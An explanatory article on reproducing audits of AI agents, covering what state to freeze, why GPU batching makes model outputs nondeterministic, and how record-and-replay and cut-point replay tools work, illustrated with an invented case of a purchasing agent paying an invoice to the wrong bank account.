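# Reproducing Audits of AI Agents with Changing Memory and Live Data Sources

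## What has to be frozen before an audit of an agent can be repeated

An AI agent is a language model that acts in repeated steps by calling tools, together with the software and stored data around it. The model itself only produces text. It acts through the harness, the ordinary software that builds the model's input and carries out its tool calls. At each step the harness assembles a context, which is all the text the model receives: standing instructions, the user's task, earlier steps, saved notes and tool results. The model's reply either ends the task or names a tool and its arguments, such as the address of a web page. The harness then makes the call, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. The full sequence of model calls, tool calls and results in one run is the trajectory.

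Each finding in an audit is a claim about an agent, together with the conditions under which the auditor observed it. A second party who doubts a finding will want to repeat the audit, but by then the agent may have saved new notes, a publisher may have edited a page the agent read, and the company hosting the model may have replaced it.

In an invented case, a machine-parts firm hands its supplier invoices to a purchasing assistant, an agent with access to the firm's mailbox, its bank and its ledger, which an outside accounting service hosts. One morning the assistant pays an invoice from a long-standing supplier but sends the money to a bank account that does not belong to the supplier. All earlier payments went to a different account. The run took 12 model calls and 11 tool calls: three reads of the assistant's own saved notes, four web fetches, two mail reads, one ledger read and the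 payment itself. Eleven of the model calls each led to one tool call, and the twelfth produced a message reporting a successful payment. The firm's auditor investigates, and the firm's insurer wants to check the auditor's work before it covers the loss.

### Where the behaviour comes from

The model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training produced, and they stay the same while the model runs. The model uses them to compute a probability for each possible next piece of text, and the sampling settings govern the choice among those pieces. The best known setting, temperature, controls how much chance enters that choice. Even temperature is easy to log wrongly. In *Replayable Financial Agents*, Khatchadourian (2026) analysed 2,957 recorded runs of agents on synthetic compliance and data-repair tasks. The logs for Anthropic's models showed a temperature of zero, but the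 requests had left the setting out, so those models had run on the provider's default.

A harness can also record answers that the model did not give. In the same set of runs, a parser read the verdict from the model's text and, when it found no permitted verdict, entered the last label on the task's list. The logs do not separate those entries from verdicts the model wrote. Some harnesses also load material from the machine they run on. Pi, an open-source harness, by default loads the instruction files, skills and extensions it finds there. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) describes an audit framework built on Pi that switches this loading off and logs whatever each session did load. Without that precaution, moving an agent to another laptop may change the agent, because the harness may load different material there.

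Tool definitions, the tool names and descriptions that the harness gives the model, also have to be frozen. Hagar cites earlier experiments in which a longer or more favourable description made models choose a tool more often.

The remaining parts change even when nobody touches the agent's code. The memory store holds notes, summaries or records that an agent writes in one session and reads in later ones. The retrieval corpus consists of the documents, databases or web pages the agent can search. Remote state is data held by services outside the agent's machine, which for the purchasing assistant means the mailbox, the ledger and the bank. The clock changes too, so an invoice that looks routine on the 3rd of the month looks overdue on the 30th. Hagar's test instructions state a fixed date for the conversation.

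Hagar's main experiment measured how much a small change in memory can affect which sources a model cites. Six models from OpenAI and Anthropic answered five questions about the 2026 United States midterm elections. Each question came with the same ten search results every time, and only the memory varied between conditions, with the model given either a short memory about the user or none. Over 3,000 trials, a sentence such as "The user likes to read" followed by a publisher's name raised the chance that this publisher appeared among the first three cited sources by 33 to 39 percentage points. For GPT-6 Luna and a right-leaning publisher, the share rose from 8% to 58%. With a memory that the user distrusted the mainstream media, Claude Opus 5.5 cited an article with a false or conspiratorial claim in 54% of answers, up from 24%; the three OpenAI models never cited one. A note that the user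 kept a houseplant had no detectable effect.

Hagar placed these memories directly before the question, where a commercial product might not put them, so the effect sizes are specific to that placement. The effect still matters for an audit, because someone who kept the model, the question and the search results but lost one sentence of memory could repeat the rest of the test faithfully and get a different answer. Hagar also separates the contents of memory from the rule that selects notes for a given turn, the format in which the harness writes them, and their position in the context, so a copy of the notes alone would not be enough to repeat the audit.

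### The argument from resetting and rerunning

An experimenter can copy an AI system, reset it and run it again under inspection. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope count this as a reason for optimism about the risks of AI in their 2023 essay "AI is easy to control". In a passage quoted by Byrnes (2023) in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, they argue that researchers can run large numbers of experiments on an AI, in simulated environments if they like, and reset its "memories" each time. They say this makes the experiments "perfectly reproducible" and stops the AI from adapting to the people who test it. Psychologists can't do the same with a volunteer who has already seen a trick question.

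The argument is at its plainest for a model with frozen weights and a fixed input. Whoever holds the file of weights can give a copy to a second party along with the exact input text, and nothing from the first experiment carries over into the next. (Outputs can still vary, for reasons of sampling and hardware.)

In a reply dated 1 December 2023, Byrnes objected that the argument covers only one kind of AI. He expects powerful future systems to learn as they work, with weights that change all the time. Once such a system reads the morning newspaper, he wrote, earlier experiments on it are "all invalid (or at least, open to question)". He exempted language models, because reading changes their prompt but not their weights. An experimenter could also include the learning in the experiment by saving the system before it reads the newspaper, letting several copies read the newspaper, and comparing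 them. That works as long as the experimenter can save everything that the reading changed.

An agent with a memory store falls between the two positions. Its weights stay fixed, as Belrose and Pope assumed, but on Friday it can read a note it saved from Monday's newspaper. The firm can reset those notes because it controls the file or database that holds them, but it cannot roll back the supplier's website or the bank. If the model runs on a provider's servers, the firm does not hold the weights either, and the model's name is weak evidence of which model is running. Hagar logs both the identifier requested and the one the provider reports. The 2023 argument therefore holds for the parts of an agent that an auditor can copy. For everything else, repeating a test depends on whether someone saved the incoming data at the time.

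People often save only part of what is needed to repeat a run. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, examined 24 systems that automate scientific research. Of these, 83% came with code, but only 38% came with the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run.

### Four questions an auditor may ask

A request to run an agent again can cover several questions. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026), a report on an open-source recorder for agent runs by its own developer, calls a rerun "a new experiment, not a reproduction", because providers change their models. It also lists what people ask after an incident: what exactly the agent did, whether anyone can trust the record, whether they can inspect or reproduce the run later, and what changed and what else that affected. Trust in the record is a separate problem. Once an auditor has a trustworthy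 record, it helps to group the remaining questions by what the auditor must hold fixed: what happened, whether it would happen again, what caused it, and whether it is still true.

To establish what happened, the auditor needs a recording, which is the saved inputs and outputs of every boundary in the run. A boundary is a point where the agent's code receives something it cannot compute for itself, such as a model reply, a tool result, the time or a random number. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) calls for separate logs from each component, including the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and whatever the tools returned, so that investigators can see what each contributed. In the invoice case, the assistant made ten reads before it paid, and the auditor can go through them in sequence to find where the new account number first appears.

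With a recording, the insurer can also do a replay, which means running the agent's code again with answers served from the recording. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes a system built this way. Because a model may answer the same prompt differently twice, the system gets identical replays by serving the saved replies without calling the model. Such a replay can confirm that the agent's code, given those twelve replies, would build the same contexts and issue the same payment order, but it doesn't show how the model would reply if called again.

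How faithfully a replay repeats an agent's run depends on what was frozen. An evaluation of Seyedkazemi Ardebili's recorder, also titled *NovaFabric* (2026), replayed ten captured runs in a mode that served stored model replies. None of the ten made a live model call, but only two ran to completion, because the mode did not handle tools and the replayed agent sent its tool calls to the real environment. In one check, it tried to open a network connection to the recorded host. If the purchasing assistant had been replayed this way with working credentials, it would have paid the invoice a second time. According to Seyedkazemi Ardebili's account of a later release, the recorder now serves saved results for supported tools and stops when a replay departs from the recording, but nobody has yet repeated the evaluation on that release.

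Whether the assistant would make the bad payment again depends on the model's tendencies, so the auditor needs a live rerun, in which the real model and real services answer afresh and a stand-in replaces the bank. One rerun is weak evidence. If the assistant makes the bad payment in one run out of ten, three reruns will all come out clean 73% of the time, and eight will do so 43% of the time. The auditor also has to define what counts as a repeat. In Khatchadourian's data-repair task, Claude Sonnet 4 gave the same verdict in all three trials on 84% of cases but called the same tools in the same order on only 26%. On one case, a negative trade price, it chose quarantine every time, but a call to escalate the problem to a human was recorded in only one of the three trials, a difference that would matter to an insurer.

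A live rerun can also mislead if its sources have changed. Suppose one of the four web pages carried the false account number and its owner has since corrected it. The rerun may now go perfectly, but we would learn almost nothing from it about the risk that morning. Khatchadourian therefore distinguishes live reruns from "controlled replay", in which the model answers afresh but the tools return frozen responses. This use of "replay" is looser than the one above, because the model is live. Controlled replay preserves the morning's conditions until the model requests something that nobody recorded, so the experimenter must decide in advance how to handle such requests.

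Even a perfect recording is not enough to establish why an agent acted as it did. It may show that the account number arrived in an email and that an old note described the supplier as trustworthy, but not whether the assistant would have paid without the note. To test that, the auditor needs a snapshot, which is a restorable copy of the agent's state at one moment, and forks, which are independent copies started from the snapshot. The auditor keeps the note in some forks and removes it from others, runs both groups many times, and compares how often each pays. Hagar's experiment similarly matched each trial with a memory to a trial without one that used the same model, question and order of sources.

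To check whether a finding still holds, auditors must test the agent again in its current state, including the notes it has added in the weeks since the audit. They don't need to restore the old state, but they must reuse the original test inputs and scoring rule, or the two results will not be comparable.

### What to keep from the invoice run

| Part of the agent | What to keep | Who can change it afterwards |
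|---|---|---|
| Weights | Model identifier requested and identifier reported; the weights file if the firm hosts the model | Model provider |
| Sampling settings | Values as actually sent in each request | The firm; the provider, where a default applies |
| Harness and instructions | Code version, instruction text, loaded extensions, parser, stopping rule | The firm |
| Tool definitions | Names, descriptions and argument formats shown to the model | The firm and the tools' suppliers |
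| Context | Full text of the 12 requests, with the 12 replies | Nobody, if saved |
| Memory store | A copy from before the first step; the three reads and what they returned; any notes written during the run | The agent itself |
| Retrieval corpus | The four pages as fetched, with addresses and times | Publishers |
| Remote state | The two mails and the ledger entry as returned; the payment order and the bank's response | Correspondents, the accounting service, the bank |
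| Clock | The time at each step, and any random numbers the code drew | Nobody, if saved |

The 12 requests and replies and the 11 tool calls with their results are most of what the firm needs to establish what happened. Forks need more, because the recording contains answers only to the requests the assistant made that morning, and a fork without the assistant's note may open a third mail or look up a different ledger entry. To answer those new requests, the firm would need the mailbox and the ledger as they stood at the time. That is far more data, and other people hold some of it.

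A manifest, which lists every component with its version or hash, helps the insurer confirm that it has the same components as the auditor. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, and it changes if the file changes. Khatchadourian warns that hashes can reveal that a value changed, but that explaining the change requires the content itself. In the study's own logs, the software had replaced the tool outputs with empty lists for the cases whose verdicts varied between trials, so nobody could later check those verdicts against the evidence. In the invoice run, the same fault would leave the auditor knowing that the assistant had read the ledger but not which account number it found there.

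## Why the same agent, run again, behaves differently

If the insurer runs the purchasing assistant again, the new run will probably differ from the original, even if the mailbox, the ledger and the web pages return exactly what they returned that morning. Some of the difference is deliberate, because at any temperature above zero the serving software chooses each token (a word or piece of a word) partly at random. Even at temperature zero, when the software always takes the highest-scoring token, the same input often produces different text because of the way graphics processors (GPUs) add numbers.

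### How an addition changes a sentence

Computers store fractional numbers with a limited number of significant digits and round after every operation, so the order in which numbers are added can change the total. Python evaluates (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0, because the 0.1 is lost to rounding when it is added to the huge number. It evaluates 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025 by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, explains in plain language how this affects language models. The lab added eight numbers that sum to zero in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

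A language model's forward pass almost never involves an operation whose order depends on which GPU core finishes first. Engineers often blamed variation between runs on this kind of timing, reasoning that thousands of cores add up the long sums behind each score in an unpredictable order. But when Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, every result was identical to the last bit.

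The lab traced the variation to batch size. A server processes requests from many users together in one batch. Kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on the GPU, divide up each sum in a way that depends partly on batch size. One core can add up a whole sum when the batch is large, but when it is small, a kernel may split the sum across several cores to keep them all in use, then combine the partial totals. The two methods round differently, so the last digits of the results depend on the number of other users' requests, though not on their content, and a customer can neither see nor control that number.

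Usually this doesn't change the output, because the leading token is far ahead of the next, but it can when two tokens nearly tie. Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, 1,000 times at temperature zero. All the replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, through Feynman's date of birth. Then 992 of them continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". By the end of 1,000 tokens there were 80 different replies, and the most common appeared only 78 times. Two of the 1,000 replies picked at random would match less than 8% of the time.

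A single changed token has such large effects because the model reads its own output as input for the next token. For *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 chat requests one at a time through a small Llama model, then sent the same requests again under ordinary load. Replies commonly matched those from the first run for hundreds of tokens, but once a reply differed, the next difference usually followed almost at once.

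### Servers that repeat themselves

Thinking Machines Lab fixed this by rewriting the kernels to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 Feynman replies then came out identical, but the new kernels were slower. On a smaller model, generating 1,000 short replies took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds after some tuning. The teams behind vLLM and SGLang, two widely used open-source programs for serving models, have since added deterministic modes based on the same principle, and LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) credits the lab's work.

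Deterministic modes also slow down requests that don't need them. Gond and colleagues measured a server producing 931 tokens per second for 11 ordinary requests. When one of the 11 required deterministic output, the whole batch went through slower kernels and throughput fell to 415 tokens per second. Their alternative generates text with the fast kernels, rechecks short stretches in a pass of fixed shape, and rolls back to the last matching token if the results differ. More than half of their requests needed no rollback.

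Several groups have since looked for faster methods. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) noticed in *Detent* that many fast kernels already give the same result in any batch, and that the variation enters when the software chooses among kernels according to the load. They therefore fixed only the few values that this choice depends on. Their server took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as the standard one, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the existing deterministic modes. *BlockLock* (2026) keeps the standard kernels and holds the batch size and shape constant for the requests being compared, while *CoRun* (2026) relies on padding and scheduling. With a slowdown as small as *Detent*'s, a firm that hosts its own model has little reason not to run it deterministically during an audit.

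An auditor who uses a server's deterministic mode should still check that it works on the model being audited. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) define deterministic serving as producing scores identical to the last bit whenever the model, deployment, prompt and starting state of the random sampler are the same. They varied the batch, how the server divided up the prompt, and whether it reused stored work from an earlier request. Reuse matters a great deal for agents because their context grows from call to call, and the server can either reuse its earlier work or recompute it. On one Llama model, vLLM's deterministic mode passed every comparison. On Google's Gemma3-4B, all four production set-ups they tried failed some comparisons in every category, and vLLM with one type of attention kernel failed all 90 comparisons that varied how the prompt was divided. Their own server passed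 all 5,488 comparisons on seven models, although it runs slower than the standard software. A mismatch in the scores does not necessarily change which token is chosen, and Qin and colleagues do not claim that every mismatch is a bug.

The guarantee also holds only within a single deployment. Thinking Machines Lab notes that a different GPU or software version may return a different value, so the insurer would need the auditor's server configuration as well as the weights.

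Customers of a hosted model have less control because they depend on the provider to run such a mode. With some models they can't even ask for temperature zero. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) reports that GPT-5 does not let users set the temperature. OpenRouter, which relays requests to many providers, says in its *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide* that Claude Opus 4.7 ignores the setting. A harness that still sends a zero would log a value that had no effect. Even where users can set the temperature, providers promise little about determinism. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) cites Google's description of its outputs as "mostly" deterministic.

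### How far runs differ in practice

In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) measured how much models' replies vary when the same question is repeated. They gave five models multiple-choice questions from eight tasks, ten times each, with temperature zero and a fixed random seed. They counted the questions on which all ten replies matched, first in exact wording and then in the answer chosen. With worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4o chose the same answer all ten times on 99.6% of a set of navigation puzzles but on only 50% of college mathematics questions, and its wording varied on every one of the mathematics questions. Accuracy on some tasks varied by 5 to 15 points between runs. Longer replies were less stable.

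In the same study, the hosted version of Llama-3-8B gave ten identical answers on 22% of the mathematics questions, but the model was deterministic when the team ran it on their own GPUs without speed optimisations. That fits the batch explanation, though Atil and colleagues could not look inside the hosted services and say they can only speculate about the cause. The models tested are also old by now.

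Comparing runs of an agent also means comparing the sequence of actions it takes. The conference abstract for Khatchadourian's *Replayable Financial Agents* reported 74 combinations of model and task, covering 12 models with 8 to 24 runs each, and concluded that models of 7 to 20 billion parameters were fully deterministic. The current version keeps 12 combinations, with three runs per case for hosted models and eight for local ones, and drops a correlation between consistency and grounding in evidence that the abstract had called critical. In its tables, Qwen 2.5 7B is the only tool-using model that repeated its decision on every case, and it did so only in the compliance task. GPT-OSS 20B, also within the abstract's size range, repeated its decision on 86% of cases in one task and 84% in the other. A third small model, Granite 3.3, scored 100% but called no tools.

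Claude Sonnet 4's decisions were more consistent than its tool calls, but on the compliance task GPT-OSS repeated its sequence of tools in 92% of cases, slightly more often than it repeated its decision. Khatchadourian warns against reading the figures as a ranking, since the model, the prompts and the provider settings varied together.

Newer models behave more like Sonnet 4. *DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026) ran GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 three times each on 100 synthetic financial cases in July 2026. On average, 95% of Terra's runs and 94% of Sonnet's gave the most common decision for the case, but only 69% and 67% followed the most common order of tools. When the comparison also included what the agent sent to each tool and what came back, the figures fell to 52% and 45%. Some of that last drop is only wording, such as the stated reason for an escalation, but some of it is a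 difference in what the agent found. On one case, Sonnet called the same four tools in the same order and escalated in all three runs, but one run phrased a search of past fixes differently and found nothing, while the other two found a record of 50 similar cases. Comparing only the final decisions, or even the tool names, would have missed this difference.

In the largest measurement, *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on 500 software-repair tasks. They ran each combination of model, harness and temperature ten times on all 500 tasks, and the share solved differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between a combination's best and worst runs. Setting the temperature to zero did not narrow this gap. For one model, DeepSWE-preview, it delayed the typical first difference between two runs from the 5th token to the 56th,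 still very early in a long run and probably before any tool had returned a result.

Setting the temperature to zero also lowered the share of tasks DeepSWE-preview solved with the researchers' own simple harness, from 31.4% at its recommended temperature to 20.4%. An auditor who sets the temperature to zero to make runs repeatable may therefore test a noticeably weaker agent than the one in use, and still not get repeatable runs.

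A small early difference can change whether an agent solves a task. In two of the runs, Qwen3-32B was asked, at temperature zero, to add the same method to a class in the Django web framework. Its reasoning was identical for the first 93 tokens, after which it planned to search for the class in one run and to check the source code in the other. In the first run, it went straight to a single file and inserted the method in the wrong place. In the second, it searched the whole directory, read more of the code and solved the task.

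An agent's success on a task is better described as a rate. With a second harness, DeepSWE-preview solved an average of 34.4% of tasks per attempt. Over five attempts, it solved 52.9% of tasks at least once but only 15.5% every time. If an auditor reports that an agent can do something and an insurer finds that it doesn't, they may have seen different runs of the same agent.

### What a small chance per call adds up to

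Suppose each model call has a 3% chance of producing a reply that differs from the recorded one, independently of the other calls. A run of *n* calls then repeats exactly with probability 0.97ⁿ. That is 69% for the purchasing assistant's 12 calls and 0.2% for a 200-call run.

| Chance that a call differs | 12 calls repeat exactly | 50 calls | 200 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 95% | 82% |
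| 1% | 89% | 61% | 13% |
| 3% | 69% | 22% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 28% | 0.5% | almost never |

The 3% is an assumption, but a plausible one. Xin and colleagues found that changing only the load on a standard server altered its final answer on 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems, or 2.5%, so the wording must have changed at least that often. The Feynman experiment shows that 3% is far too low for long replies. An agent's calls vary widely in length, and a page of reasoning contains many more near-ties than a request to open one email.

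The calculation also assumes that calls are independent, but calls in the same run share a server and a time of day. Suppose half of all runs fall in quiet periods, when no call ever differs, and half in busy ones, when each call has a 6% chance of differing. The average is still 3%, but a 12-call run repeats exactly 74% of the time, and a 200-call run about 50% of the time instead of 0.2%. The longer the run, the more its chance of repeating exactly depends on whether differences are spread evenly or clustered, and nobody outside the provider can easily tell which.

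After the first difference, the model is reading a different context, so its replies have no reason to match the recording and later differences can't be treated as independent. A 3% rate therefore doesn't mean that about one reply in 33 will differ and the rest will match. Runs can also diverge immediately. In *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026), which ran clinical agents repeatedly on the same cases, the median run diverged from its counterpart at the first position in three of four experimental conditions.

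Two runs that differ in wording may still do the same thing. The assistant could write "I'll check the ledger" or "Checking the ledger now" and make an identical call. The 69% is the chance of an exact repeat and doesn't measure how often the money would go to the wrong account. Khatchadourian's newer figures suggest that decisions vary much less between runs than the steps leading to them, but the Django runs show that a trivial change in wording can also change the outcome.

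### Recomputing what the model computed

Much of an audit can be done without the model generating the same text again. Apart from rounding differences, the model does a fixed calculation on the tokens so far, and chance enters only when the serving software picks the next token. An auditor who has the weights and the stored tokens can feed those tokens back in without sampling and recompute the model's activations, the numbers each layer passes to the next.

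The procedure also takes little compute. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) gives an algorithm in which the checker joins the input to the recorded output, runs the model once over the whole sequence, and reads off the scores for the next token at every position. With the original random seed, the checker can then draw a token from each set of scores and compare it with the recorded one.

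In the invoice case, this would let the auditor see how close the assistant came to acting differently. When the assistant chose the new account number, the old one may have been almost as likely or much less likely. However, the auditor has to find the point where the assistant made that choice. If it had already named the account in its reasoning, it would be nearly certain to copy the same number into the payment order a few lines later, so the number's score there would be high even if the earlier choice had been close.

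The recomputed numbers will not exactly match the originals. When Xin and colleagues had a training program recompute text that a standard server had produced, between 1.0% and 47.7% of tokens matched to the last bit, depending on the set-up. One reason is that the server produced the text token by token, whereas the recomputation processes the whole sequence at once and groups the sums differently. Discrepancies in the last digits should rarely matter to an auditor looking for a strong signal. *DiFR* (2025) is designed to handle them. In one of its methods, the provider saves a compressed fingerprint of the activations at each token, and a verifier recomputes the activations and compares fingerprints. They don't need to share a sampling seed.

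A wrong prompt distorts a rerun more than rounding does. *Exposure Is Not Commitment* (2026), a study that reads agents' activations at the moment they choose a tool, warns that an apparent signal may be an artefact if the prompt differs from the one the model received. The study therefore records whether each activation came from the exact stored input or from one reconstructed from exported fields. A firm that saved the emails and notes separately, but not the full context, could provide only a reconstructed input.

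None of this is available to an auditor who has only an API, the interface through which customers send text to a hosted model. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) includes a case study on detecting lies, in which the auditor's access expands from the reply text to word probabilities and then to the hidden layers. API customers get the text and sometimes a few of the probabilities, while the activations stay on the provider's machines. Resending the stored conversation produces a new reply but no measurements of the old one. Some providers also return only a summary of the model's reasoning, so the customer doesn't have the full token sequence either. Running the stored text through an open-weight model would produce that model's activations, not those of the model being audited.

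The insurer could ask the provider to do the recomputation if the provider still has the old weights. The insurer would then have to trust the provider's result unless a third party with access to those weights could check it.

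## Recording tool calls and replaying them

A replay doesn't require the model provider's help, because ordinary code that gets the same inputs in the same order will run the same way again. Programmers used this method to debug other software long before agents existed.

Mozilla's debugger rr is a well-known tool for recording and replaying programs. *Lightweight Record-and-Replay for Intermittent Tests Failures* (2019) explains that rr intercepts operating system calls whose results can vary, saves the results, and records the order in which the program's threads (parts that can run at the same time) ran. During replay, it returns the saved results and runs the threads in the same order. The logs are large, and because rr runs threads one at a time, it slows down programs that do a lot of work in parallel. According to *Engineering Record And Replay For Deployability* (2017), rr can also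 take checksums of the program's memory while recording and compare them with the replay, which helps to find subtle errors.

Web developers record less because their programs mostly exchange requests and responses with other servers. A library such as VCR.py saves each pair in a file called a cassette, and later tests read the responses from the cassette instead of contacting the server. An agent's tool calls are similar to these exchanges, and the recorders described below work at roughly this level. *Good to Go* (2026) describes a different use of recordings, in which a system records an agent doing a routine job once, then repeats the saved tool calls later with current values filled in. Those repeats are new actions, so they provide no evidence about the first run.

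### The procedure

Recording and replaying an agent takes six steps.

1. A developer puts a wrapper, a small function that intercepts the call, around each boundary in the agent's code.
2. During the run, the wrapper passes each request on, waits for the answer and saves both, along with the boundary's name, its place in the sequence and version data such as the model identifier and sampling settings.
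3. For a replay, someone starts the same code on the same task with the wrappers switched to replay mode.
4. Each time the code reaches a boundary, the wrapper looks for a matching entry and returns the saved answer without making the call.
5. If nothing matches, the wrapper follows a rule that the experimenter chose in advance, such as stopping.
6. At the end, the experimenter compares the two sequences. A difference means that the code or its configuration changed, or that the recording missed an input.

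*Repair or Resample?* (2026), which uses replay to debug teams of agents, lists the conditions for replay to work. The task, starting state, code and configuration must stay fixed, and the code between boundaries must behave the same way given the same inputs. The recording must contain every model reply, tool result, outside input and scheduling decision that affected the run, and the replay must check each request before answering it. The model and the outside services don't need to be repeatable.

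Step 2 has to record failed calls as well as successful ones. Khatchadourian wants retries kept distinct from the attempts they follow, because a later success can otherwise obscure the earlier attempt. Khatchadourian also wants missing data kept distinct from an empty result. The empty lists in Khatchadourian's own logs made those two hard to tell apart, which would matter if the ledger had no entry for the supplier's new account.

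*PACE* (2026), a security system that restricts what agents may do with their tools, comes with a manifest that lists the code version, the software container, the revision of the model under test, the random seed and hashes of several prompts and settings. Its replay succeeds only if every deterministic field matches the record.

### Matching a request to its saved answer

Step 4 can work in two main ways. ActiveGraph, the system that *The Log is the Agent* describes, uses hashes. For a model call, it hashes the whole request: instructions, messages, model identifier, tool definitions and the required output format. For a tool call, it uses the tool's name and a hash of the arguments. Changing one character produces a different hash, so the agent never receives a response recorded for a different request.

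This also makes hash matching brittle. If the firm corrects a spelling mistake in the assistant's standing instructions, which every request includes, none of the 12 model requests will match. Standardizing the format of requests before hashing them can reduce the problem. Khatchadourian gives the example of a tool that ignores the order of its input fields, and warns against discarding fields just to make runs agree more often, since a changed account number usually matters. The recorder also needs to store the order of identical requests, because their answers can differ, as they would if the assistant had checked the firm's bank balance before and after the payment.

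*Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026), an open-source recorder by two Microsoft employees, matches calls by name and occurrence instead. It labels each passage through a boundary, called a crossing, with the boundary's name and a number, so three model calls become agent[1], agent[2] and agent[3]. On replay, the third model call gets the third saved reply. If the code crosses a boundary more or fewer times than it did during recording, the replay stops with an error.

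A developer can therefore reword the instructions and keep using the old recording. However, the check only counts crossings. If a new version of the harness opened the assistant's two emails in reverse order, each request would get the contents of the other email and the count would still be right. Chawla and Koul acknowledge that the check can miss reordering, and say that an order-sensitive digest would catch it but isn't in the release they evaluated. *Repair or Resample?* avoids the problem by checking both the position and the content of a request before returning a saved answer.

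When a request doesn't match, ActiveGraph's response depends on the mode. In strict mode, it reruns the code, compares each new event with the recorded one, and stops with an error at the first difference. In permissive mode, the default when someone loads a saved run, it sends the unmatched request as a fresh call and adds the answer to the new run. Cassette libraries have long offered a similar choice. VCR.py's "none" mode replays saved responses and raises an error for any new request, while "new_episodes" replays what it has and records anything new. rOpenSci's *Record modes* describes the same modes in an R library, where a setting determines which parts of a request have to match. The documentation for both libraries recommends "none" for code that makes potentially dangerous requests, which includes an agent that can send money.

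### An agent built on its own log

Chronicle attaches to an existing agent, whereas ActiveGraph requires developers to build the agent on top of the recording. ActiveGraph records every rule, model reply, tool call and result as an event in a log that it can add to but never edit. It computes the agent's current state, including anything the agent remembers, by working through the log from the beginning. Each event carries a timestamp, the name of the component that produced it and a pointer to the event that triggered it.

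If the purchasing assistant ran on such a system, the auditor could follow the pointers from the payment back to the model request that led to it. But that request would contain the results of all ten reads, and the pointers wouldn't show which of them had influenced the model.

The code between events must not read the clock or draw random numbers directly, contact outside services except through the framework, or depend on shared data that changes between runs. Nothing enforces these rules when a developer writes the code, so a function that breaks them works normally until a strict replay reports the first event that came out differently. Although this catches the problem late, it is still useful for finding inputs that the recording missed.

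*The Log is the Agent* demonstrates its software on a task of researching three companies for an investor, which produces 671 events, including 103 model calls and 48 tool calls. Two runs give identical logs, but the demonstration uses saved answers to all its calls, so this shows only that the software adds no variation of its own. The paper reports no large-scale tests, and it notes that each replay must process the entire log, which takes a lot of computation for long-running agents.

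### Running only part of the agent live

A full replay can't show whether a repair works. If the firm adds a check to its payment tool and then takes every answer from the recording, the tool never runs, and the replay reproduces the bad payment regardless of the new code. Chawla and Koul solve this with cut-point replay, in which the developer runs chosen crossings live with new code and takes the answers to all the others from the recording.

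The tests cover six small agents, each of which calls a model, then a tool, then the model again. One takes a refund amount from the order number, one sends money in the wrong currency, one reads a dollar amount as a number of shares, one emails far too many people, one pays out to a substituted account, and one deletes a production file. In the share-trading case, a request for about $1,000 of stock leads the tool to sell 1,000 shares worth about $190,000. The repaired tool has a cap that blocks the order. The test takes the first model reply from the recording, runs the order tool and the final model call live, and checks that the cap took effect.

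On all six incidents, the test failed the faulty tool and passed both the repaired tool and a version with a harmless edit. A baseline test that took every answer from the recording failed all three versions each time, because the recording always returned the original unsafe result.

Chawla and Koul then made 192 mutants of the repaired tools. A mutant is a copy of a program with one small change, such as "greater than" in place of "greater than or equal to", and a good test should catch the harmful ones. The cut-point tests caught 51 of the 192, and the baseline caught none because it never ran the tools. Of the 141 that the cut-point tests missed, 110 behaved just like the original on the recorded input, so no test built from that recording could have caught them. The other 31 changed details such as a status label but still blocked the unsafe action. The cut-point tests therefore caught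 62% of the 82 mutants that changed the tool's behaviour on the recorded input, including every mutant that allowed the recorded unsafe action. However, a payment check that compared only the first four digits of an account number might also pass such a test, if the two accounts in the recording differed in those digits.

Recording added a median of 23 microseconds per crossing, or 0.008% of a 300-millisecond model call. At that rate, it would add about half a millisecond to the invoice run, which had 23 crossings. With a small Qwen model running on a laptop, calls averaged 3,136 milliseconds with recording on and 3,045 with it off, a difference well within the normal variation between calls. Storage grows faster than the added time because each model request repeats the whole context so far, but text takes up little space.

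The benchmark's main limit is that all six agents run fixed code instead of a model. Twenty full replays came out identical, but nothing in those agents could have varied. The result therefore shows that the replay software works, but it does not test recordings from a live provider. The incidents are also short, with no loops or retries, and Chawla and Koul wrote the faults, the repairs and the tests together. They present the six-out-of-six score as a check on the mechanism, not as a measure of how well the method finds faults in general.

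### A new payment check for the invoice run

Suppose the insurer begins with a full replay of the invoice run. The recording supplies every model reply and the results of all ten reads. When the eleventh reply orders the payment, the recording supplies the bank's response from that morning, and no money moves. If the hash of every request matches the one recorded, the replay has confirmed that the code makes the same requests when given the same responses. *Proof of Execution* (2026), a design for verifying agents' actions, calls this kind of fidelity "internal" consistency. It doesn't mean that the outside world is unchanged.

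Next, the firm writes code that compares the account number on each payment order with the accounts it has used to pay that supplier before. To test the code, the insurer replays the first 11 model replies and the ten reads from the recording, and runs the payment tool live with the new code and a stand-in for the bank.

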